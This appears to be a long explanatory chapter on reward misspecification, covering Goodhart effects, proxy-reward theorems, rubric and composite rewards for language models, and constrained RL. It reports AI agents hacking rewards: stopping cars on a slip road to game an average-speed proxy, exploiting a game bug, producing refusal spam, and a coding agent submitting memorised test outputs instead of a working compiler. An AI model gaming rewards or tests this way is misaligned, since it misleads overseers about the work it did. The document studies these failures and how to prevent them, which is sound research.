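Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that act almost without randomness, does not prevent reward hacking, because both sets still allow small changes in every direction. But Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward, and any finite list of policies that do not all behave identically, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. The list could contain every policy that never acts at random, which is why the attic-and-bedroom proxy was safe at first, and why the step-function reward misled an agent only when it could gamble.

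The theorem establishes only that harm is possible. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts every policy that the proxy wrongly ranks low, but most of these do not matter because the agent is very unlikely to find them. An agent learning to wash dishes, for instance, is very unlikely to discover a way to solve climate change. Simple policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward are more worrying. The agent may adopt one early in training, which leads the designer to trust the proxy, and then abandon it as the proxy reward rises.

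### How often the true reward drops

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens in small simulated worlds. They used square grids with up to 14 cells on a side, smaller grids with a cliff along one edge, branching trees, and randomly generated worlds with up to 512 states. In each world they drew two random reward functions, R₀ and R₁, and took R₀ as the true reward. They then made a series of ten proxies by mixing the two:

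R = (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁

The proxy equals the true reward when t is 0 and has nothing to do with it when t is 1.

For each proxy, Karwowski and colleagues computed the resulting policy at different levels of optimisation pressure. One of their two methods adds a bonus for acting at random. When the bonus is large, the policy is close to random, and as the bonus shrinks, the policy approaches the best one for the proxy. They counted a drop whenever the true reward at full pressure was lower than at some weaker pressure.

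The experiments produced 30,400 data points, and the true reward dropped in 19.3% of experiments. In the rest, optimising the wrong reward more strongly did not lower the true reward, but the true reward could still end up far below its maximum.

The percentage depends on the worlds and proxies in the sample. Designers don't typically write rewards as random mixtures, and some of the proxies were almost identical to the true reward. The drops were also mostly small. In follow-up experiments, regression lines imply an average drop of roughly 1 to 3% of the range between the worst and the best policy, including experiments without a drop.

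The follow-up experiments also tested what makes a drop larger. The more a proxy's direction differed from the true reward's, the larger the drop (a correlation of 0.29) and the earlier in optimisation it began. Drops were also slightly larger for agents that gave more weight to later rewards (a correlation of 0.07). The number of states made no significant difference, which suggests that the problem does not fade in larger environments, though all the environments tested were small enough for a computer to solve directly.

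### Why the path turns

To explain the drops, Karwowski and colleagues treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its occupancies. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners, usually in far more than three dimensions. The corners are policies that never act at random. Because returns are linear in the occupancies, a reward corresponds to a direction in this space, and the best policy for it is the point furthest in that direction.

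Only the component of a reward parallel to the polytope affects how the reward ranks policies. If these components of two rewards point in the same direction, the rewards rank all policies identically. Potential-based shaping adds a vector perpendicular to the polytope, so it doesn't change the ranking.

Suppose training starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first it follows the proxy's direction, and if the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees away, the true reward rises too. Eventually the path hits a face, which represents a limit on what the agent can do. Training must then move along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy, and this new direction may lower the true reward.

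A sum with the wrong weights illustrates this in two dimensions. Suppose a hospital robot can deliver at most 10 meals per shift to wards A and B combined. The proxy reward gives 3 points for each meal delivered to ward A and 2 for each meal delivered to ward B, but the true values are 1 for ward A and 2 for ward B. The robot starts by delivering one meal to each ward. Meal counts are averages over many shifts, so they can be fractions.

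| Stage of training | Meals for ward A | Meals for ward B | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Halfway to the limit | 3.4 | 2.6 | 15.4 | 8.6 |
| At the limit of 10 meals | 5.8 | 4.2 | 25.8 | 14.2 |
| Halfway along the limit | 7.9 | 2.1 | 27.9 | 12.1 |
| Best policy for the proxy | 10.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 |

Until the robot reaches capacity, it adds three meals for ward A for every two for ward B, and both rewards rise. After that, it can serve more meals to ward A only by serving fewer to ward B. Each meal it moves from B to A adds 1 to the proxy and subtracts 1 from the true reward. The weights were wrong from the start, but they did little harm while the robot had spare capacity, because it could add meals for one ward without taking them from the other.

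The true reward does not always drop when optimisation hits a face. If only ward A's meals had any true value, the true reward would keep rising along the limit, from 5.8 to 10. Karwowski and colleagues show that the true reward can start to fall only if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than the angle between the proxy and the direction pointing straight out of the face. A proxy at a smaller angle to the true reward is therefore safer. In the hospital example, the two angles are about 30 and 11 degrees.

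The condition also explains why drops become more likely as optimisation continues. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, along the steepest path, the proxy never rises faster on one stretch than on the stretch before it. In the example, the proxy gains 3.6 per unit of distance before the limit and 0.7 after it. As the gain slows, the proxy points more directly out of the face, so a smaller difference between the true reward and the proxy is enough to make the true reward fall. Slowing gains are therefore a warning sign, and Karwowski and colleagues use them to decide when to stop training early.

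Real learning algorithms follow the steepest path only roughly. Even so, a slightly wrong direction and a limit on what the agent can do are enough to explain why the gap widens, without any noise, faulty sensor or clever agent.

### Larger networks, finer control and longer training

Pan and colleagues tested proxies closer to those designers write. They used four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river. They built nine faulty rewards and trained networks of different sizes on each. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. The table shows whether larger networks earned less true reward, and whether the drop was sudden because the agent had switched to a different kind of behaviour.

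| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalises acceleration too little | no | no |
| Traffic | penalises lane changes too little | yes | yes |
| Traffic | uses average speed instead of commuting time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | measures speed only near the merge | yes | yes |
| Epidemic | penalises harm to health too little | no | no |
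| Epidemic | leaves out political cost | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | gives smooth movement too little weight | no | no |
| Riverraid | penalises shooting | no | no |
| Insulin | uses health risk instead of cost | yes | no |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and in four of these cases it fell suddenly.

In one traffic task, cars on a slip road try to join a highway, and the policy controls the acceleration of some of them. The proxy is average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the highway a little. Networks above a certain size instead learned to stop their cars on the slip road, which can keep the average speed higher. In a hypothetical example, if 19 highway cars slow from 25 to 23 m/s to let in one car at 20 m/s, the average speed is 22.85 m/s. If that car stops and the others stay at 25 m/s, the average is 23.75 m/s, even though the people in the stopped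 car never reach their destination.

In the epidemic task, the policy tightens, relaxes or keeps social-distancing rules each day, choosing among five levels. The simulated population is based on Austin, Texas, and the policy receives test results but not the true number of infections. The proxy reward includes health and the economy but not politics. Policies with larger networks tightened the rules sooner, before hospitals showed much strain, and so kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as misaligned because strict rules without visible infections may cause unrest. A public-health official might well prefer the larger network's policy, so whether it is misaligned depends on whether the true reward should include political consequences.

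The insulin result is open to a similar objection. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units. Even so, they calculated that the larger networks' treatment cost more overall. The higher cost is worse for a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, but many patients would pay it for the lower risk.

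Pan and colleagues varied the agents' abilities in other ways. In a traffic task, they rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Smaller steps gave the agent finer control, which left the proxy reward roughly constant but lowered the true reward. In the epidemic task, more testing gave the agent better information and tended to lower the true reward slightly.

Longer training had a similar effect in Riverraid. With the proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight, both rewards rose at first, but the true reward later fell. The table lists this proxy as harmless because it covers only the effect of network size. It also lists the shooting penalty as harmless, because larger networks flew better and so scored more points. But some agents trained with that penalty exploited a bug that stops the plane at the start of the level, where it survives without firing a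 shot. The count of five out of nine therefore omits some failures.

Checking that the proxy and the true reward correlate would not have ruled out these failures. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs of a policy, once when less than 1% of training was complete and once when the proxy was at its highest. The correlation was lower after training but in most cases still strongly positive, even where the true reward had fallen. It was negative only in the merging task with average speed as the proxy. The sudden shifts also make it risky to extrapolate from small networks, because a designer who tested only those would have seen cars merging normally.

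### What later work has found

Pan and colleagues' 2022 results came from agents that were small networks, each trained on a single task. Later experiments with language models do not support a simple rule that more capable models hack more.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer questions about images and refuse risky requests. A much larger model judged the results. One reward depended only on the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. With this reward, the share of answers that counted as hacking fell from 42.6% for the smallest model to 18.3% for the largest, but the judge still rated 54.9% of the largest model's answers as worse than its answers before this training. A reward that also compared answers with a reference lowered the hacking rates of the smallest and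 largest models to 25.5% and 11.9%.

Pan and colleagues treated network size and training time as two measures of optimisation power. In this experiment, the two had opposite effects. Larger models hacked the reward less, but as the smallest model trained for longer on the refusal-friendly reward, its proxy reward rose and the quality of its answers fell.

The learning algorithm also affected how much hacking occurred. Yao and colleagues tested an extreme reward that gave 5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. On the smallest model, RLOO raised the reward fastest and GRPO slowest. Across the sizes tested, 67 to 68% of answers counted as hacking with RLOO, compared with 48 to 53% with GRPO. With a third algorithm, DAPO, the share fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion. The algorithm that best maximises a sound reward may therefore be a poor choice when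 the reward is faulty.

Coding agents show a similar pattern. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a data-format parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that check each feature separately, but not a second set that uses the features together. Almost all agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between the visible and hidden pass rates was smaller for stronger models but not zero for any of them, and it grew with the size of the task. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length. In one case, an agent submitted a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs instead of a working compiler.

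Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which probably overstates how much hacking occurred. A weak model that tries to build a working database without gaming the tests, but can't make the parts work together, would also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Some of the stronger models' advantage may therefore be better programming. Giving agents more attempts to improve their code did not reliably close the gap, and the most severe cases often got worse.

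In other experiments, larger models hacked more. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a threshold in model size in one training environment. A model with 1.5 billion parameters ended with a hack rate of 8%, while models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families ended at 45 to 50%. The small model had also learned little about what the evaluator would accept. This fits the sudden shifts in the traffic simulations, since an agent can't exploit a flaw that is too complicated for it to learn.

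Model size can also determine whether reward hacking survives further training. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) took models that already hacked their rewards and trained them further on labels they had helped generate. This reduced hacking in 58% of runs on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, but in none of the runs on models with 70 billion, where the hack rate rose by 23% on average. The paper suggests that larger models hack more coherently, which makes the behaviour harder to disturb, but the test at this size had only ten runs for each type of flawed model.

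Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on text-based games where the researchers could verify whether a model had cheated. For most models and games, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty. A more capable model is better at finding exploits but needs them less often, because it can solve more tasks honestly. It might therefore hack less than a weaker model on an easy task and more on a task that neither can solve, though none of these experiments tested that directly.

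Forecasts based on earlier, weaker models may also fail. Wang and colleagues note that when a language model trains against a learned reward, the gap between proxy and true quality grows with optimisation along predictable curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which established those curves, warned that they might break down once models can actively manipulate the proxy. Its experiments could not test this because the models were too weak to attempt such manipulation.

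## Weighted checklists as rewards for language models

Many language models are trained with the same kind of weighted-sum reward as the robots in earlier sections, but the scores being summed come from automatic checks on the text or from a second language model that grades it.

### Composite rewards and rubric rewards

A composite reward combines a few checks that a program can run. For a model that solves maths problems, it might be

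r = w₁ × correct + w₂ × format + w₃ × short

Each term indicates whether the response passes one check. "Correct" means the final answer matches the known one, "format" means the working and the answer appear between the required markers, and "short" means the response stays under a length limit. Some designers penalize length instead of rewarding brevity.

Many questions have no answer that a program can check. For these, designers use a rubric, a list of criteria written for one particular question, and a grader, usually another language model, marks each criterion as met or not. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, combine the marks by

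r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and wⱼ is the weight on that criterion. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between questions with long and short rubrics. A language model wrote the rubrics from reference answers, with 7.5 criteria per question on average, and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers then set the weights by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They phrased the pitfalls so that a response earns the weight by avoiding the mistake.

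### A safe dose and an unsafe one

One of the published rubrics concerns a 65 kg man with severe acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 mEq (a unit of dose), but the reference answer is about 150 mEq because correcting the acidosis too quickly is risky.

The table applies the hand-set weights to two invented responses. The safe one recommends 150 mEq and explains why, without any calculation. The unsafe one works through the formula and the patient's data, then recommends all 780 mEq.

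| Criterion | Weight | Safe response | Unsafe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Explains why a partial correction comes first | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then the lower dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 or 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit, a measure of the excess acid | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
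| Mentions the risk of correcting too quickly | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Reward (total divided by 5.3)** | | **0.49** | **0.38 or 0.51** |

The fourth criterion has two parts, and the unsafe response, which recommends five times the safe dose, meets only the first. If a strict grader gives it no points for this criterion, the safe response wins. If a lenient grader gives it 0.7, the unsafe response wins. Each criterion is sensible on its own, but when the scores are added, points for arithmetic can make up for a dangerous recommendation.

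### Adding up before normalising

Summing also affects how the model learns from the rewards. The GRPO algorithm works in four steps:

1. The model writes several responses to the same question.
2. The program adds up the rewards for each response.
3. It subtracts the group's average total from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. This is called normalising, and the result is the response's advantage.
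4. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that the third step can erase the size of the difference between totals. In a group of two responses scored on two equally weighted pass-or-fail checks, totals of 0 and 2 have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 0 and 1 have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the advantages are the same.

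| First response passes | Second response passes | Totals | Advantages, summed first | Advantages, normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | format | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| neither | both | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| format | both | 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| correct | format | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Summing the rewards first gives the model the same signal for a wrong but well-formatted response as for one that is both right and well formatted. In the last row, the model learns nothing from a comparison between a right answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format.

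Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel a weight. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of 0.01. If both responses are correct but only one is short, the totals are 1.01 and 1, but the advantages are still 0.71 and −0.71. The small weight has its intended effect only in groups where correctness also varies.

The main reward can often be the same for every response in a group. In one training run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight responses eventually received full rubric credit in 41.2% of groups. Only length penalties or other extra terms could still separate those responses. If the program adds such terms before normalising, normalisation scales even a small one up to a full-size signal.

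When several terms do vary, the one with the widest spread can dominate. *Decomposer* (2026), which describes a model that turns written music into programs, warns that this can happen even if the other terms have substantial weights.

GDPO, the method Liu and colleagues propose, instead normalises each reward within the group before weighting and adding the results, then rescales the totals across the whole training batch. The last column of the table omits this rescaling. Under GDPO, passing both checks gives twice the signal of passing one, and the signal from a reward with a weight of 0.01 stays small compared with the signal from groups in which correctness varies.

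Separate normalisation does not recover every difference. The first and third rows still match, and the last row is still zero. Liu and colleagues give an example with three responses, two of which pass only the first check while the third passes only the second. Their formula gives normalised values of 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first check and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second. With equal weights these cancel, so the advantages are zero, although Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would produce nonzero ones.

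### What separate normalisation achieved

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on several tasks. For one task, they trained models on maths problems, with a reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The table shows how a 7-billion-parameter model did on AIME, a difficult maths competition.

| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
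| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Summed first | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Normalised separately | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Summed first, length reward only for correct answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Normalised separately, length reward only for correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the plain length reward, both methods made the model less accurate than it was before training, though accuracy fell less with GDPO. This happened because a model can learn to shorten its answers more easily than it can learn to make them correct. In training curves for a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness dropped.

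Lowering the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the share rose clearly only at 0.25. The weights cancelling out could explain part of this when the rewards are summed first, but the same happened with GDPO, which suggests that the main cause is the difference in difficulty. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better than lowering its weight, and with GDPO it raised accuracy above the original level.

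GDPO's gains were smaller or absent on other tests. On MATH, an easier test, the same model scored 94.1% with summing first and 93.9% with GDPO. With two rewards, GDPO raised the share of passed tests on four sets of programming problems by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. With a third reward, for programs that run without errors, the two methods had about equal pass rates, but GDPO produced fewer overlong responses and fewer bugs.

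A designer might instead keep the sum but stop dividing by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues tried this when training a small model to call software tools. Averaged over five runs, the model trained this way put 0% of its calls in the required format, compared with 76.3% with ordinary GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO.

### A search agent that answered fewer questions correctly

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a composite reward that failed over a long training run. The agent was a language model with 4 billion parameters that answers questions by searching for information. When Verma rewarded only correct answers, its performance stopped improving below that of a smaller published agent, so Verma added four terms for good search behaviour:

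r = F1 + a × grounding − b × cost − c × repetition − d × invalid actions

F1 measures how much the answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer, so a partly right answer earns partial credit. Grounding measures how well the retrieved text supports the answer. The other terms penalise the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed commands. The agent could earn the grounding reward and avoid the penalties even if its answer was wrong. If it ran one search and copied a wrong name from the results, it lost only the F1 term.

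At step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the correct ones on 26.8% of held-out questions. At step 1,000, the training reward was about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. The other measures looked good, with grounding at about 88% and roughly one search per question. Around step 1,302, the run broke down as responses grew to the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the run broke down again at step 1,416.

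Verma then made the extra terms depend on correctness:

r = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding and the three penalties)

where σ is the logistic function, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. The extra terms count for nothing when F1 is 0, for 31% of their value when it is 0.5 and for 73% when it is 1. Verma reports that this stopped the reward hacking. One side effect is that a completely wrong answer no longer incurs any penalty for wasted searches.

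A later comparison only partly supports Verma's claim that the sum itself caused the breakdown. Another run with an ungated sum did worse than the gated version but did not collapse. A run with F1 alone did collapse, after the agent filled its responses with needless searches. The sum therefore explains the lost accuracy better than it explains the breakdown, and the agent apparently needed some reward for behaviour.

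Verma also tried four versions of separate normalisation on this agent, and none beat the gated sum. Verma's explanation is that the five rewards tend to move together, and that putting them on the same scale gave correctness no more influence than the penalty for repeated searches. In Liu and colleagues' method, a designer could restore that influence by giving correctness a larger weight after normalising. The failed runs are also weak evidence against separate normalisation, because one crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory.

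### When the grader is too generous

Rubric rewards add another source of error because the scores are a model's judgments. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias, and noise. Biases include a preference for long responses and for responses that claim to be correct. In this account, reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias while true quality stays flat or falls.

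A constant bias would be harmless. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that it would shift all scores equally, so it could not make a stronger judge's scores fall while the training grader's scores rose. Researchers can therefore detect the problem by having a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses throughout training.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and science questions, once with a weak grader and once with a strong one. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the response newly met according to the training grader and had a panel of three leading models check them. They then calculated the weighted share that all three models rejected.

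| Grader in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, then, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. The most common error, as in the bicarbonate example, was accepting a response that met only one part of a two-part criterion. This accounted for about a third of the wrongly awarded credits. Both graders made similar kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

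### When the rubric is incomplete

A stronger grader solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues asked a panel of judges to compare the original model with the medical model trained under the strong grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

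The researchers sorted 12,956 criteria by what they check. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those about being correct or leaving something out carried only 8.6%. Listing facts that a good response should mention is much easier than listing every way a response could mislead. Training raised the share of "contains" criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share it met of the other kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This fits the earlier theorem on missing terms, although the rubrics did contain some criteria for the qualities that declined. Each setting had only one training run.

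*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found an even larger gap and attributed it to the weighted sum. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on medical rubrics, then scored it on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage uses detailed criteria for each question, much like those in training. Appropriateness uses separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the response states clearly that someone needs emergency care. A language model applied both sets of criteria.

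| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, where a group counts only if the response meets all of it | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score from the grader | 34.9 | 36.7 |

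The model trained on the weighted sum replied to "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the advice to seek care must not be buried in a long text.

The researchers detected this incentive without training a model, by editing the original model's responses to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the weighted sum changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Making both edits to a response could therefore raise its reward.

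The two studies disagree about the cause. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to criteria missing from the rubric, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the way the criteria are combined. The table supports both explanations in part. Grouping the same criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness, and a single overall score recovered 10.7, so summing the criteria caused part of the loss. But more than 60% of the loss remained under either alternative, and missing criteria could account for some of that.

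The effect also varied by field. In one comparison, weighted sums lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Two judges who saw no rubric also preferred the trained model's writing almost every time. The researchers do not know why writing improved.

### The case for checklists

Despite these failures, a checklist has an advantage over a single learned score, because people can read it. A designer cannot tell from a reward model's score of 0.7 which quality earned the points. With a rubric, the designer can see which criteria a response met, correct a badly worded criterion and track each one during training. Mahmoud and colleagues could measure the imbalance in their rubrics only because the rubrics were lists of weighted sentences. Verma recommends logging every term of a composite reward separately, so that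 a designer can see which one rises as accuracy falls.

Rubrics can also be used to score tasks that programs cannot check, and they can add information even when a program can check the answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, notes that a reward for the right final answer does not measure the quality of the reasoning behind it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a flawed reward that scores a valid proof and a fabricated argument equally. A criterion about the reasoning could lead to different scores for the two, if the grader can tell them apart.

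Direct comparisons have mostly favoured checklists. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) used checklists to rank responses and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the rankings. Some checklist items came with a small program to verify them. The trained model scored 5.4%, 6.9% and 6.4% higher than the original, in relative terms, on three tests of following instructions and answering hard questions. Other kinds of AI feedback gave mixed results.

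Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with a grader that rates each response from 1 to 10. They tested the trained models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Overall rating with a rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
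| Overall rating with a rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Overall rating with a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

On HealthBench, the rubric method scored about 8 points higher than the plain rating when neither had a reference answer, and about 4 points higher when both did. However, HealthBench is a weighted rubric, so models trained on rubrics have an advantage on it. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the coverage score, which came from HealthBench, rose while appropriateness fell. GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, avoids this problem, and there the rubric method beat the plain rating by up to 7% in relative terms.

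These results also support using a checklist more strongly than they support adding up its scores. In all three rubric rows, the grader gave a single rating based on the whole rubric, a method that did better overall than the weighted sum in Gunjal and colleagues' main experiments. They describe fixed sums as easier to control and interpret, but sometimes brittle. The importance labels may also matter little, since the score was 38.8% without them and 37.2% with the full rubric. An overall rating avoids hand-set weights, but the grader then determines how much each criterion counts, and the designer can no longer read the relative weights from the formula.

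## Ways to write a better reward

In the bicarbonate example, points for arithmetic could make up for a dangerous dose. A designer can prevent such trade-offs by removing the dangerous quantity from the sum and limiting it separately. Designers who keep the sum can choose its terms and weights more systematically, have a language model write it, or test it before training an agent on it.

### Limits instead of penalties

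A constrained Markov decision process has a reward to maximise and one or more costs, each with a limit. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, define the task as finding the policy π that

maximises J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b

where J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected total of a cost such as energy or crashes, and b is the limit on that cost. In the earlier example of car trips worth 10 each, the designer had to work out that a standard of one crash per 100,000 km meant a penalty of a million. With a constraint, the designer can write down the crash rate itself.

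The usual way to solve such a problem is to give the cost a weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and maximise

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − b)

For any fixed λ this is an ordinary weighted sum, but here the algorithm adjusts λ during training. It improves the policy for a while, measures the cost, and then sets

λ ← max(0, λ + β(J_C(π) − b))

where β is a step size. The weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent stays below it.

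Suppose a hospital robot delivers 12x − x² meals per shift when it uses x units of energy, since driving faster takes more energy per meal. The hospital wants it to use at most 4 units. If the reward is meals delivered minus a penalty of λ per unit of energy, the robot earns the most at x = (12 − λ)/2. Later the hospital moves its kitchen closer to the wards, and the robot can deliver 16x − x² meals.

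| Weight on energy | Energy used at first | Energy used after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Fixed at 4 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Fixed at 8 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Adjusted by the algorithm | 4.0 (weight settles at 4) | 4.0 (weight settles at 8) |

A designer could find the fixed penalty of 4 by trial and error, but that penalty would stop working when the kitchen moved. The multiplier adjusts to the new value if training continues. Before the move, starting from 0 with β = 1, it rises to 2, 3 and 3.5 on its way to 4, while energy use falls from 6 to 5, 4.5 and 4.25.

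### A humanoid robot that walks on less power

Huang and colleagues applied this method to BRUCE, a humanoid robot 70 cm tall. They first trained it with PPO and a fixed penalty on energy, trying nine weights between 0.001 and 0.1. Small weights did not reduce energy use, and large ones made the robot fall often. None of the nine gave a satisfactory balance.

They then replaced the penalty with a limit of 60 joules per 24-second episode, an average of 2.5 watts, and added a second constraint that kept left and right steps symmetrical. In simulation, energy use settled near 60 joules whether the multiplier's step size was 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. (The paper prints the update for λ with a minus sign before β, which would lower the weight when the robot used too much energy. Its description of training has the weight rising, as it should.)

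At roughly the same speed on the real robot, the constrained policy averaged 1.75 watts over ten short runs, PPO averaged 3.91, and a conventional controller that plans steps from a model of the robot averaged 9.12. In three simulators, PPO used only 1.3 to 1.4 times as much power as the constrained policy at a similar speed, so part of the saving on the real robot may come from differences in how well the two policies transferred from simulation.

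The researchers still had to choose the limit. They knew that PPO's walk used about 100 joules, so they tried limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and judged that 60 gave the best trade-off between energy and stability. Walking faster, at 0.2 m/s, needed a higher limit of 80 joules. Although trying five limits is not much less work than trying nine weights, an engineer can relate 60 joules to the size of a battery, but not a weight of 0.03.

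Twelve other reward terms, including speed tracking and foot clearance, kept their hand-set weights. When Huang and colleagues turned three of these into constraints as well, the robot stayed upright for less time, and none of the algorithms they tried met the limit on collisions between the robot's own limbs.

### A task made only of limits

In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) replaced the reward with constraints. Their robot, Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs with wheels and must stand up from any starting pose. They required every joint to end within a thousandth of a radian or metre of its target and the body to end almost level. They also allowed no falls, no contact between the body and the floor, and no leg swinging faster than 2 radians per second. Because the reward is zero, the only weights are the multipliers on these constraints.

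Policies trained on five hand-written rewards all failed to reach the upright pose in simulation, while a policy trained only on the pose and fall limits succeeded. With all the limits in place, the real robot stood up from all 19 test poses. Ishihara and colleagues don't claim that every possible reward would have failed.

The reward weight for a level body rose until the robot had learned to finish level, then fell, which let training concentrate on harder limits. The weights on floor contact and leg speed can never fall, because their limit is zero violations and the robot cannot do better than zero. Even so, the body touched the floor for 0.6% of the task in simulated tests.

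The method suits tasks with a definite end point. Ishihara and colleagues acknowledge that it poorly suits goals such as walking as fast as possible, where more is always better. A constraint also gives the agent no reason to do better than required, much as the cleaning robot had no reason to continue after removing 80% of the dirt.

### Where constraints break

The multiplier can overshoot. If the hospital sets β to 4 instead of 1, the weight jumps between 0 and 8 forever, and the robot alternates between 6 and 2 units of energy. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such instability as a widely recognised problem even with a single multiplier.

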